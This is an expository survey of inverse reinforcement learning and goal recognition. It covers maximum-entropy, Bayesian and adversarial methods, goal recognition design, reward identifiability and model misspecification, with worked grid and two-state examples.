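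Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The model treated the road network's more than 300,000 segments as states and used 22 features to describe road type, speed, lanes and turns. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement over the fastest route is modest, and the simpler action-by-action model achieved most of it. They also used the learned costs to guess the destinations of unfinished trips, which is goal recognition.

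When outcomes are random, the 2008 formula relies on an approximation that makes the model actor too fond of risk. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain and another pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both are worth 1 on average, but the formula weights each action by its average exponentiated reward, which is 2.72 for the safe action and 4.19 for the gamble. The model therefore gambles 61% of the time. The later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each choice depend only on what has already happened, and splits these two actions evenly. It replaces the ordinary Q-function with a "soft" one:

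Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning replaces the maximum over action values with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, so a road that leads to two good routes counts for more than a road that leads to one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem at the time.

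### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir get their probability distribution over reward functions by applying Bayes' rule to the observed choices, with Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model:

P(R | O) ∝ P(R) × the product, over the observed pairs (s, a), of exp(β Q\*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′; R)),

where P(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R and Q\* is the Q-function of the optimal policy for R.

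In the two-state world, the action that leads to state 2 has a higher Q\* than its alternative by γ(R(2) − R(1)), whichever state the actor is in. Suppose that γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the difference R(2) − R(1) is −1, 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. The probability of choosing that action is then 0.29, 0.50 or 0.71 at each step. After one switch to state 2 and nine stays there, the posterior probabilities of the three differences are about 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.97. A Bayesian observer would now think it unlikely, but still possible, that the actor is indifferent between the states, which includes the case of an all-zero reward.

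Designers can express what they know about a problem through the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior around zero when most states probably don't matter. For problems that resemble planning, they suggest a prior that favours extreme values, so that most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones. For an adventure game, they used a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. They also proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior when the actor's policy is optimal and fully known. They preferred the average reward function to the most probable one because the posterior often has several peaks. The optimal policy for the average also minimizes the expected loss over the posterior, so a learner that has to act needs to find the optimal policy for only that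 one reward function.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by sampling reward vectors. It begins with a random reward vector and its optimal policy. It then proposes a neighbouring vector, checks whether the current policy is still optimal and updates the policy if it isn't. It accepts or rejects the move according to how probable the new vector is relative to the old one. Tests on random worlds with 10 to 1,000 states used two kinds of imperfect actor, one that had stopped learning slightly too early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Averaging the sampled rewards gave a reward and a policy that were both closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's were.

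### The planning problem inside the loop

All these methods take a lot of computation because comparing a guessed reward with the demonstrations requires working out how an actor with that reward would behave, which means solving a planning or reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng solve one in every round. The maximum-entropy method makes a full backward and forward pass for every adjustment of the weights. PolicyWalk needs an optimal policy for every reward vector it visits, and the number of steps in Ramachandran and Amir's guarantee grows with the square of the number of states, so ten times as many states can require a hundred times as many steps. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu note in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that how far ahead this inner computation looks affects both the accuracy of the reward and the amount of computation.

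For a robot arm or a car with continuous controls, even the sum Z(θ) is out of reach. Adversarial methods get round it by training two neural networks against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the actor. The other is a classifier that tries to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the recorded ones. Generative adversarial imitation learning works this way but leaves no reward function behind. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, builds the reward into the classifier. According to Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the actor is

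D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is the learned reward and π is the current policy.

Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier takes a few steps towards separating the two sets of pairs, which raises f on what the actor did. The policy then takes a few steps towards a higher total of f(s, a) − log π(a | s), where the second term encourages varied behaviour. Neither network has to finish training before the other is updated, so the method never solves a reinforcement learning problem to completion for a reward that will soon be replaced.

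When the policy matches the actor, the best classifier outputs D = ½ everywhere, so f(s, a) = log π(a | s). For the hesitant actors in the two-state world, f is log 0.75 for heading to state 2 and log 0.25 for the alternative. The difference is 1.10, as with maximum entropy. In general, though, f mixes the reward for an action with the value of the states it leads to. A variant of AIRL separates the two so that the reward still works when the transitions change, but it needs the next state, which may be missing from recorded data or partly hidden environments.

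The saving makes the method less reliable. Silue and colleagues tried AIRL on two-player limit hold'em poker, where a player learns the result only at the end of a hand, and found that it struggled to infer an informative reward. Their variant adds a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. It needed fewer samples and learned more steadily in both poker and standard control tasks. When the true rewards of the recorded play are available, the variant also pulls the learned reward towards them, so it is given part of what inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to infer.

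### Recent methods and their uses

Much work from 2024 to 2026 tries to reduce the repeated planning in the inner loop. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) keep the soft Q-function but drop the repeated planning. They first train an ordinary classifier to predict the actor's next action, then use a series of regressions to recover the reward from the classifier's probabilities. Either stage can use any good off-the-shelf prediction model.

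Among Bayesian methods, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples Q-values and computes the reward from them, which takes much less computation than computing Q-values from a reward. It scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states. Variational methods, such as the one in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), avoid sampling by fitting a distribution from a family the designer picks in advance, so they can miss a posterior whose shape the family doesn't include. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior's uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to ask for next.

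Other researchers work with the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this approach to imperfect demonstrators. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) plans with an average of the set, much as Ramachandran and Amir plan with the average of the posterior.

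Driving and robotics are the most common applications in this literature. The 2026 variational paper cites work on driving, robots that move politely among people, and human-robot walking. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) cites a study of ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) cites a review of inverse reinforcement learning for language models.

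In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi distinguish between using a learned reward to train a new agent and using it to predict the behaviour of an existing one. In a well-known case of training, researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres. Prediction covers taxi routes, pedestrian movements and the route of a patrol that an intruder wants to evade. A third use is explanation, where the reward itself is the result, as when a poker program models an opponent's attitude to money.

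These uses demand different degrees of accuracy. Feature matching is enough to train an agent for the same task. Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar roads requires weights that are right for situations the demonstrations never covered, and explaining the actor's behaviour requires knowing its real reward. Success is also hard to measure. Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number is misleading, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Counting the states where the learned policy agrees with the actor's can hide one disastrous mistake. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing how much true reward the two policies obtain, but researchers can do that only when they know the true reward, as in a simulation.

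## Is picking a goal from a list a special case of inferring a reward?

Picking a goal from a list is, in most respects, a special case of inferring a reward. A designer can rewrite each candidate goal as a reward function, and a Bayesian method that infers rewards will then choose among the goals. The equivalence has a technical limit involving discounting, and several practical limits because the two fields use different data and have different purposes.

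### Writing a goal as a reward

For a candidate goal g, let the reward be

r_g(s, a) = −c(a) while g is false in s, and 0 once g is true,

where c(a) is the cost of action a. The actor pays for every action until it reaches the goal, and then the charges stop. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward is minus the cost of the plan, so an actor that maximizes r_g follows a cheapest plan for g. Q_g(s, a) is then minus the cost of taking action a and continuing along the cheapest plan from wherever a leads.

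The next step is to take Ramachandran and Amir's posterior over reward functions and give prior probability only to the reward functions of the goals in G. The behavioural model is still Boltzmann rationality, and the posterior becomes

P(g | O) ∝ P(g) × the product, over the observed pairs (s, a), of exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′)).

This formula takes a list of goals, a prior and some observations, and returns a probability for each goal, just as a probabilistic goal recognizer does. Ramachandran and Amir's prior for planning problems is a step toward such a list, because it favors reward functions with a few high-reward goal states. But if every cell of an 11 by 11 grid can be either ordinary or a goal, there are 2¹²¹ possible reward functions, more than 10³⁶. A list of candidate goals gives all but a handful of them a probability of zero.

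Whether goal recognition is strictly a special case depends on the discount factor. Ramachandran and Amir assume that γ is below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, every step has a reward of −1, and the only way to the goal is through a gate with a reward of −20. An actor that discounts never opens the gate, because wandering outside forever gives it a total reward of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −10. An actor that doesn't discount opens the gate, because its total reward would fall without limit if it stayed outside.

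Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, note that any discounted reward problem can be converted into an equivalent goal problem, but not the reverse. The standard conversion makes the world end with probability 1 − γ after each action and treats that ending as the goal. Each action costs a fixed amount minus its reward. The actor can't affect when the world ends, so the fixed amount doesn't influence its choices, and the behaviour with the lowest expected cost has the highest expected reward.

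After this conversion, however, every reward function has the same goal, and actors differ only in their costs, which goal recognizers usually assume are known. So although planning for goals is the more general way to describe behaviour, inferring a goal when the costs are known is the narrower inference problem.

### The grid, one step at a time

In the grid example, the walker starts at (0,0), takes two steps north and may be heading for A at (0,4), B at (4,4) or C at (4,0). With β = 1, the formula scores each step relative to the three other steps the walker could have taken.

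For A, stepping north makes the route 4 steps long, and stepping in any other direction makes it 6. The probability of north is therefore 1 / (1 + 3e⁻²), or 0.71. For B, north and east both make the route 8 steps long, and south and west make it 10, so the probability of north is 0.44. For C, only east is on the shortest route, and north has a probability of 0.10. The second step north is even less likely for C, because both east and south would now bring the walker closer.

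| Goal | First step north | Second step north | Both steps | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0,4) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| B (4,4) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| C (4,0) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The cost-difference method gave 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01 for the same two steps. The two methods agree on the order, but the gap between them widens as the walker continues north. This is the probability that each gives to A:

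| Steps north so far | Action by action | Cost difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 4 (the walker is at A) | 0.87 | 0.64 |

At every step, a walker going to B could have gone east without lengthening the route. The action-by-action formula multiplies the likelihood for B by 0.44 each time the walker goes north instead. The cost-difference method compares whole plans, and four steps north followed by four steps east is one of the shortest plans for B, so the cost difference for B stays at 0 however many steps north the walker takes. With a perfectly reliable actor, the action-by-action probability of A after two steps is 0.80, compared with 0.82 from counting shortest routes and at most 0.67 from the cost difference.

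The action-by-action method has the opposite weakness. It treats four steps north as four separate choices, each giving new evidence against B. If a person always walks as far north as necessary before turning, the four steps reflect only one choice, and the method will be overconfident about where the person is going.

Its result also depends on how the designer writes the goal as a reward. Amado and colleagues give a positive reward for reaching the goal and none elsewhere, with discounting to favor shorter routes. On the grid, this produces the same best routes as penalizing each step. But with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, because the Q-values of good and bad steps differ by only about 0.1. With a reward of 10, they are 0.70, 0.26 and 0.03. Boltzmann rationality is sensitive to the size of these differences, so two reward functions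 with the same best policies can give different evidence about the goal.

The formula also requires every action and the state in which the actor took it. If the recognizer missed the walker's first step, it would have to consider every way the walker could have reached (0,1). In their 2011 paper, Ramírez and Geffner handle such gaps by simulating, for each goal, many runs of an actor that follows the Boltzmann policy. The likelihood is the share of runs that contain the observed actions in the right order.

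They also allow the actor to be uncertain about the world. In their example, a man searches three drawers for one or both of two items. One item is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2. The other is in drawer 1 with probability 0.1. When he looks in a drawer, he overlooks an item there 20% of the time. The recognizer observes him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The most likely explanation is that he wants the item that is probably in drawer 1 and thinks he missed it. The probability of this goal rises from 0.40 to 0.53, while the probability that he wants only the other item falls from 0.40 to 0.31.

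### A model between the two fields

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning, Bayesian inverse planning and plan recognition as related approaches. Bayesian inverse planning, the approach of Baker and colleagues, is close to the reduction above. In their 2009 maze model, standing still or moving horizontally or vertically costs 1 and moving diagonally costs √2, until the actor reaches its goal and the costs stop. The model combines the kind of likelihood used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a Boltzmann policy over single actions, with the kind of hypotheses used in goal recognition, a short list of destinations.

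Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model to find out what kinds of goal people attribute to others. In one, the actor has a single fixed goal. In another, its goal can change on the way. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit before its final destination. They also tested a rule based only on the actor's most recent move.

The first experiment was the alien maze task described earlier. In a follow-up, people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete walks by the same alien from different starting points, all ending at the same place. After each walk, they predicted whether the alien would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average judgements.

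| Version | Rate the goal during the walk | Rate the goal at an earlier point | Predict a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The high correlations in the opening experiment are weaker evidence for inverse planning than they seem, since the rule about the most recent move did almost as well and most trials couldn't distinguish the two. They differed on trials where the alien had passed up the short cut to B through the wall and its latest moves fitted both A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B on these trials, while the simple rule predicted about equal ratings.

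The fixed-goal version did badly at judging earlier goals because it has to give the same answer for every point on a path. Its best-fitting β in the opening experiment was 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the version with changing goals. It could explain a detour only as carelessness, so its best fit assumed a less reliable actor. A low fitted β can therefore mean that the list of hypotheses is too simple, even if the actor is quite reliable.

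Predicting a new route is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, since people saw several complete runs and had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. They inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly detoured through the same spot for no visible reason, but not when a wall explained the change of direction. Larger detours and more runs made the inference stronger. A model in which goals can change fails here because it treats each detour as a change of goal, and so predicts more arbitrary changes.

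No single version matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues found that, in each experiment, the version that matched best was also the one that made the aliens' paths most probable. They suggest that people may choose which kind of goal to consider as well as the particular goal. All the experiments used simple mazes, where human planning may be unusually close to optimal, and participants in the first two knew the possible destinations.

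In later experiments, reported in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied people's judgements about an actor's goal in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. People relied most on the actor's actions, but the timing of the actions and whether a goal was solvable also mattered in some cases, especially when the actions were uninformative. The reduction cannot account for timing because its likelihood depends only on states and actions.

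Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked 100 people to guess which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Exact Bayesian inference over every possible word, between 145 and 807 in each scenario, overlapped with people's guesses by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that tracked only a few candidate words at a time did slightly better, at 0.33 to 0.36. A Boltzmann likelihood may describe how people judge a goal once they have thought of it, but they don't seem to weigh every goal on a long list.

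### Where the reduction stops helping

The two problems share a formula, but researchers usually apply it in different circumstances.

| | Goal recognition | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | A short list of goals, with known costs | Every reward function of a chosen form |
| Data | One run, usually unfinished and often with gaps | Many runs, usually complete, ideally from varied starting points |
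| Model needed | Actions, their effects and their costs | Transition probabilities, or an environment to practise in |
| Output | A goal, or a probability for each goal | A reward function to reuse in new situations |
| Timing | Ideally while the actor is still moving | After the demonstrations are finished |
| Cost | One or two plans, or one Q-function, per goal | Usually a planning problem for each reward function tried |
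| Main failure | The true goal isn't on the list, or the actor's costs differ from the recognizer's | Many reward functions fit, and the chosen one predicts badly elsewhere |

When there is little data, the result depends heavily on the list. On the grid, every cell above A in its column explains the two steps north exactly as well as A does, so A gets a probability of 0.72 only because those cells aren't listed. Without the list, even unlimited observations of behaviour may not determine the reward. Stuart Russell's original statement of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, accordingly requires measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances".

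A short list also allows quick answers. Once a recognizer has the Q-function for every goal, it only looks up one row of Q-values per goal after each new action. Most of the computation goes into preparing the Q-functions, which have to cover every state the actor might reach. Ramírez and Geffner's largest test, a kitchen with 69,120 states and five possible dishes, took about 10 seconds. But a planning domain with 100 independent facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many for a complete Q-function. A classical planner avoids this by searching only for the plans it needs.

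Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also avoid computing complete Q-functions by assuming that the actor plans only a little at each step. The computation is then proportional to the number of goals times the planning effort per step times the number of steps. Speed matters less if the recognizer can wait, and Masters and Vered found that when a paper doesn't specify when observations arrive, the recognizer usually receives them all before it starts.

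The reduction also can't represent unknown trade-offs, because the costs c(a) are fixed in the recognizer's model and only the goal is uncertain. Abbeel and Ng developed their method for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to weigh competing considerations. Two drivers with the same destination can accept very different levels of risk to get there sooner, but a recognizer that infers only the destination would treat them as the same.

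A recognizer can also infer the wrong goal when a person's preferences are unknown. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who walks either to a grocery store in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the store take equally long, but the person nearly always chooses the one that starts north, through a park. When this person sets off east, a recognizer that uses only distances rates the store and work about equally likely. Suppose one in ten trips to the store starts east, compared with half of trips to work. With equal priors, the probability of work after a step east is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. A recognizer has to learn this preference from earlier trips, so several systems combine the two methods.

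Goals that concern the whole journey are difficult for both fields. Suppose the walker wants to collect a parcel at C and deliver it to B. The walker ends at the same position whether or not it visited C, so no reward that depends only on the current position can express this goal. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that most methods learn only rewards with this limitation. Their method infers a reward machine, which tracks the stage of a task the actor has reached and assigns rewards accordingly. This required them to define a new space of reward functions, include the history in the demonstrations and change the search procedure.

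In planning, the designer can use a simpler remedy if they know in advance which part of the history matters. Adding the fact "the walker has the parcel" to the domain records that part of the history in the current state, and "the parcel is at B" becomes an ordinary goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner added facts in the same way to record whether the observed actions had happened.

However, each added fact can double the number of states, and the list of goals grows as well. In Baker and colleagues' last experiment, the subgoal and the final goal could each be any square of a 17 by 8 grid, which gives roughly 18,000 combinations. The list is still finite, but it is far longer than the three destinations in the first experiment, and it covers only journeys with a single stop.

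## How much can behaviour reveal about a goal or a reward?

A recognizer can calculate correctly and still infer the wrong goal or reward. The behaviour may fit several goals or rewards equally well, or the recognizer's model of how the actor chooses actions to get what it wants may be wrong.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

Good plans for different goals often begin the same way, so many candidate goals fit when a recognizer has seen only a few actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* notes that further actions make the goals easier to separate. How many it takes depends on the layout of the world. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an optimal actor can take while its path still fits optimal plans for two or more candidate goals.

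On the grid, with A at (0,4), B at (4,4) and C at (4,0), the value is 4. A shortest route to B can run north through A or east through C. After four steps north, the walker may have arrived at A or be halfway to B, and only a fifth step shows which. Some walkers show their goal much sooner, since a step north and then a step east fits only B.

Keren and colleagues prove that once the recognizer has seen more actions than this number, without missing any, at most one goal still fits. No goal fits if the actor has wasted a step or has some other goal. A walker heading for A never takes a fifth step, so the recognizer can be sure of A only when it sees the walker stop.

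An ordinary planner can compute the value. Two copies of the actor start together, one aiming for each goal, and the planner finds the joint plan with the lowest total. A separate action adds 1 to the total, and an action the copies take together adds slightly less than 2. The copies can't rejoin once they split up, so the best joint plan keeps them together as long as possible. The reduction for shared actions must be small enough that leaving a shortest route never lowers the total. For A and B, any reduction below 1/4 per shared step works, because four shared steps then lower the total by less than the 1 that an extra step adds. The designer repeats this for every pair of goals and takes the largest result.

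The measure also helps designers change the world so that actors reveal their goals earlier. In Keren and colleagues' example, an airport has one entrance and two gates, and passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn. A single barrier cuts the value from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. On the grid, the value can't drop below 1 without lengthening a route, because a shortest route to A must start north, one to C must start east, and one to B must start in one of those two directions. Closing the eastward steps from (0,2), (0,3) and (0,4) and the northward steps from (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0) reduces the value to 1.

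These results assume an optimal actor, deterministic actions and a recognizer that sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al., 2015) extends the measure to suboptimal actors. If the walker may waste up to two steps, the value on the grid rises from 4 to 6, because a six-step walk to A can also be the start of a ten-step walk to B.

Recognizing the whole plan can take longer than recognizing the goal. Two shortest routes to B may differ only in whether the walker finishes with "north, east" or "east, north", so the route can still be unclear after six steps. Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) define a separate measure for this in *Plan Recognition Design*. In their football example, a player who runs may be about to block, which is defending, or to kick, which is attacking. Seeing the run leaves both the goal and the plan unclear, and the next observation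 reveals both. The measures for goals and plans were always equal in two of the three domains they tested.

A good recognizer should not commit to one goal while several still fit the behaviour. *WoRD* (2026), a method for tracking a moving agent from noisy measurements, explicitly requires its probabilities to stay spread over several goals during the early behaviour those goals share, and to settle on the true goal once the behaviour becomes distinctive.

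### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even unlimited demonstrations, because the data can only narrow it down to a set.

The simplest source of ambiguity is the scale of the reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the best policy, and it affects a Boltzmann-rational actor's behaviour in the same way as multiplying β by that constant. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't tell whether the actor has strong preferences or chooses reliably.

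Potential shaping is less obvious. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The actor receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over any run these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In the two-state world, suppose the original reward is 1 for each moment spent in state 2 and 0 for state 1. With γ = 0.9, Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1, the new reward is 0.9 for every action that leads to state 2 and 0 for any other. The original reward describes an actor who likes being in state 2 and the new one describes an actor who likes heading there, but both actors behave identically in this world.

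Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for maximum-entropy behaviour. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that gives each state a number. Exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and v its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′), with the sum running over the next states s′.

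Here λ is the weight on entropy and corresponds to 1/β. The policy gives no information about v, so the observer can choose v freely. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free.

Consider actors in the two-state world who head for state 2 three times in four, whichever state they are in. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all three of these reward functions fit them perfectly:

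| v(1) and v(2) | In state 1, go to 2 | In state 1, stay | In state 2, stay | In state 2, go to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 0 and 1.22 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0 and 10 | −9.29 | −1.39 | 0.71 | 8.61 |

The reward is for the action in the top row and for the state in the middle row. In the bottom row, the largest reward is for leaving state 2, but the actors usually stay there because getting back would reduce their reward by 9.29.

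### Narrowing the set

Demonstrations from different circumstances help here, whereas more of the same kind don't. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can usually be determined, up to an added constant, from the behaviour of two actors who share it but have different discount factors or act in worlds with different transition probabilities. For example, a more impatient actor with the same reward as the others and γ = 0.5 would head for state 2 75% of the time under the top row, 65% under the middle row and 5% under the bottom row, so its behaviour would show which row is right.

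The circumstances have to differ enough for an observer to tell the rewards apart. At γ = 0.89 the three figures would be 75.0%, 74.8% and 73.1%, and an observer would need more than 100,000 choices to separate the first two reliably. In some pairs of worlds the reward stays ambiguous however long the observer watches. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this happens in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first world and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way, neither actor's behaviour reveals the change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same condition for two experts.

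Observers can also make assumptions about the form of the reward. If it depends only on the state, only the middle row of the table still applies, apart from an added constant. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because it arises at every step. Its example is an agent that moves from one place to another, either because it likes the second place or because it dislikes the first.

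One of their remedies is to prefer the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recorded behaviour, fitting one reward to as many steps as it can explain before starting on a new one. They prove that this gives the smallest number of changes. Another remedy is to look for a reward built from as few features as possible, with the algorithm finding both the features and their weights. Both assumptions can be wrong. For instance, the first is wrong about a person who often changes their mind.

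Demonstrators of differing skill also provide information about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes a known limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. For each demonstrator, the method keeps all the rewards under which the demonstrator stays within its limit. The feasible reward set consists of the rewards kept for every demonstrator.

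Suppose the rewards for the two states in the two-state world are at least 0 and add up to 1. An optimal demonstrator that goes straight to state 2 and stays there shows only that R(2) is between 1/2 and 1. With γ = 0.9, it spends 90% of its discounted time in state 2. A suboptimal demonstrator spends 60% of its discounted time there, and its declared loss relative to optimal behaviour is at most 0.1 per step on average. Then 0.3 × (R(2) − R(1)) can't exceed 0.1, so R(2) is at most 2/3. The suboptimal demonstration therefore limits how much better state 2 can be, which the optimal one doesn't.

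Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the paper proves that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations nobody else covered and has a tight enough limit. With sufficient coverage, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal. But the method depends on the declared limits being correct. If the clumsy demonstrator really loses 0.2 per step, the true R(2) is about 0.83, which the method has excluded. Adding demonstrators also never removes the reward that is the same everywhere, because all behaviour is optimal under it. The paper adds further criteria for choosing a reward from the set.

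### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the reward often doesn't matter. According to Skalse and colleagues, it does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a robot that has to do the demonstrated task in the demonstrated world can use any reward in the table.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that how much behaviour reveals about a reward depends on how the actor chooses its actions. If the actor is Boltzmann-rational or maximizes causal entropy, all the rewards that fit its behaviour rank every policy in the same order, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. If the actor always behaves optimally, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but can disagree about all the others. For example, an observer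 can learn from a perfect driver how to drive perfectly without learning whether speeding is worse than tailgating.

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of transitions may produce different behaviour if the transitions change. If a kettle blows a fuse one time in ten, a reward of 10 for boiling and 0 for a blown fuse averages 9 per attempt, and so does a reward of 0 for boiling and 90 for a blown fuse. The two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour with that kettle. Given a choice of kettles, an agent with the second reward would look for the one most likely to blow the fuse.

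Skalse and Abate prove that this danger exists for all three standard behavioural models. After any change in the transitions, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour rank policies in essentially opposite orders. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. These worst-case results show that a disastrous reward can fit the data, but not that a learning method is likely to pick one. A method that prefers simple rewards would probably avoid the reward for blown fuses.

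### When the behavioural model is wrong

So far the observer has known how the actor's behaviour depends on its reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what happens when the observer assumes one behavioural model and the actor follows another. They call the assumed model robust if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. Their 2024 paper extends these results. The table lists the departures to which each model is robust, given unlimited data.

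| Assumed model | Best policies still right | Ranking of all policies still right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any actor that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Only a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a different weight on entropy |

An observer who wrongly assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational can often still infer the best policy. Suppose the person picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, whether it is slightly better or much better. The observer will still identify the better action in every state, but will conclude that all mistakes are equally bad.

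Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximization are both standard models of behaviour, but an observer who assumes the first can infer the wrong reward from an actor who follows the second. Suppose one road leads to two routes worth 1 each and another leads to a single route worth 1.2. The second road is better, but an entropy-maximizing driver takes the first 62% of the time because it offers more routes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the first road leads to the best route.

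None of the three is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transitions. Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 ten steps later, and their γ is 0.9. The later reward is worth 1.05 to them today, so they choose it slightly more often. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 and gets everything else right will infer that the later reward is 1.75. An assistant that uses this figure with the person's true γ will value the later reward at 0.61 today and always take the immediate one. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in γ, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong, and they note that researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

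Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee that a small difference in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward. The difference can come from any source, including estimating a policy from a limited sample. The proof uses actors who are nearly indifferent between actions. If somebody picks one of two actions 50.1% of the time, a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses the inferred preference. They accept that rewards that produce such indifference are unlikely and suggest excluding them, for example by setting a minimum size.

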